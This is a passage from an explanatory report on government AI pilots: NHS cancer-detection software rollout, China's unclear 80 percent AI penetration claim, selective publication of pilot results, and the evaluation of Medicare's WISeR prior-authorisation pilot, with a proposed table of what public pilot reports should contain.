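Staff who were already busy had to work through large amounts of technical information to choose a product. Hospitals then had to connect it to old computer systems that differed from site to site. Some clinicians were sceptical, or worried about who would be responsible for a missed diagnosis. These problems were bigger obstacles than the software's accuracy. Trusts did better when they had dedicated project managers and shared expertise with neighbouring trusts.

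A small pilot with volunteer hospitals will probably reveal none of these problems, partly because nobody has to manage a purchase for dozens of trusts at once. A government could find them earlier by including a few hospitals with old systems and reluctant staff, and recording how many hours each hospital spends on installation.

Ramsay and colleagues studied the purchase and early use of the software, so their results cover how many trusts had started using it but not how many cancers it found. A health minister would also need figures from before and after the software arrived on how long patients waited from scan to diagnosis, how many cancers radiologists missed and how many healthy people had further scans. The delay makes this comparison harder, since a trust that starts in 2025 may be using a different version from the one its neighbour started with a year earlier.

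### What does China's 80 percent measure?

In late 2026 Chinese officials said AI was moving from individual pilots to coordinated use across research, production and distribution. Xinhua, citing the country's planning agency, reported on 1 December that the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries had passed 80 percent.

Xinhua did not define the rate. It could be the share of companies that use AI for anything, or the share of industries with some notable use. The definition matters because 80 of 100 companies could each use AI for only one of their 20 main tasks, which would be 80 percent of companies but 4 percent of tasks. The figure can't be compared with the government's 70 percent target for 2027, which covers new smart devices, agents and similar applications. All of these definitions count AI use whether or not the AI works well.

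The evidence officials offered was mostly about factories. According to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), Wang Ruomeng of the planning agency cited more than 10,000 advanced smart factories that use AI to inspect products, monitor production and diagnose faults. Their use of AI is a good reason to expect more of it in factories, where a manager can count defective parts at the end of each shift, but it doesn't show that a diagnostic system is ready for use in a hospital.

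Two experts in these reports were more cautious. Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, said strict reliability requirements, varied conditions and costs still make AI hard to deploy at scale, even in manufacturing. The economist Zhu Keli said many earlier applications had never got past sample projects. He warned that health care, education and public administration should not put concepts ahead of practical results.

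Zhu's advice would be easier to follow if the planning agency gave each sector its own conditions for moving on from pilots. An AI system in a hospital might need to be compared with ordinary care, while one in a warehouse might need only a month of accurate stock counts. Chinese officials do hold some products back. Only two of the nine groups chosen for the national self-driving pilot had an approved car by the end of 2025. But a general announcement that AI has moved beyond pilots puts pressure on a hospital manager who thinks a particular system hasn't.

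### How often do pilots stop?

Nobody seems to keep a count of government AI pilots that ended early or failed. The closest thing to such a record covers Medicare's pilot programs, which it calls models, because the law requires the government to publish an evaluation of each one. These evaluations show that most of the models did not save money. Few of them involved AI, but they show that an agency can publish many disappointing results and continue to run pilots.

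Elsewhere, good results are more likely than bad ones to become public. China's transport ministry collects successful projects for others to copy, and the public can read a European sandbox's exit report only if the company agrees. The AI Airlock is a partial exception, because it published the finding that one of TORTUS's safeguards made no measurable difference to real consultations.

Publishing only successes can make a useless product look effective. Suppose ten hospitals try software that has no effect on missed tumours. By chance, the number of missed tumours falls by 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent in four of them, stays the same in two, and rises by 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent in the other four. The average change is zero. If the ministry publishes only the three best results, other hospitals will read that the software reduces missed tumours by an average of 15 percent.

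Even a legal duty to publish evaluations may not produce them in time to inform a decision. Section 1115A requires evaluations "in a timely fashion" but sets no date. In June 2026, Democrats in Congress wrote to CMS asking for more data on WISeR (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). Much of what the public knows about the pilot's first months came out through a lawsuit. EFF's records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them refused more than it approved. Those figures could reflect much wasteful treatment or many wrongful refusals, and only a fuller report could show which.

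### What a public report should contain

A useful report would let a doctor, bank manager or transport official elsewhere decide whether to copy the pilot. WISeR shows what this would involve.

| What to publish | What it would mean for WISeR |
|---|---|
| The test for expansion, set in advance | The highest acceptable share of refusals that independent doctors consider wrong |
| Every outcome, with the number of cases | Requests approved, refused, resubmitted and won on appeal, for each company |
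| The worst delays as well as the average | The share of requests answered within three days, and the longest wait |
| A fair comparison | The same treatments in other states, and in regions where people review requests without AI |
| What happened to the people affected | Pain, surgery and hospital stays among patients whose requests were refused |
| Changes during the pilot | The dates on which a company updated its software or approved requests automatically |
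| The full cost | Savings after fees, substitute treatments and the time doctors spend on requests |
| The decision and the reasons for it | Why the secretary expanded, modified or ended the pilot |

The row about the people affected is probably the most important, because filling it in is expensive and nobody involved has much reason to pay for it. A company can count its own refusals in seconds, but somebody has to telephone patients to learn that a man who was refused an injection now takes opioids instead.

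Companies may object that such a report would reveal trade secrets or help people cheat. The second objection is partly valid in finance, where a bank should not publish the exact signs its fraud detector uses. But the bank can publish how many frauds the detector missed and how many genuine payments it blocked, because these totals don't reveal how to get past it. Small pilots also have to protect privacy, since neighbours might recognise the only patient in a county with a rare disease. The evaluator can combine small groups in the public version and give the regulator the details.

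Governments could make missing reports easier to notice by registering every pilot before it starts, along with its main measure and the date its results are due. Leading medical journals have required similar registration for clinical trials since 2005. Researchers still leave some trials unpublished, but anyone can look up a trial and see that its results are overdue.
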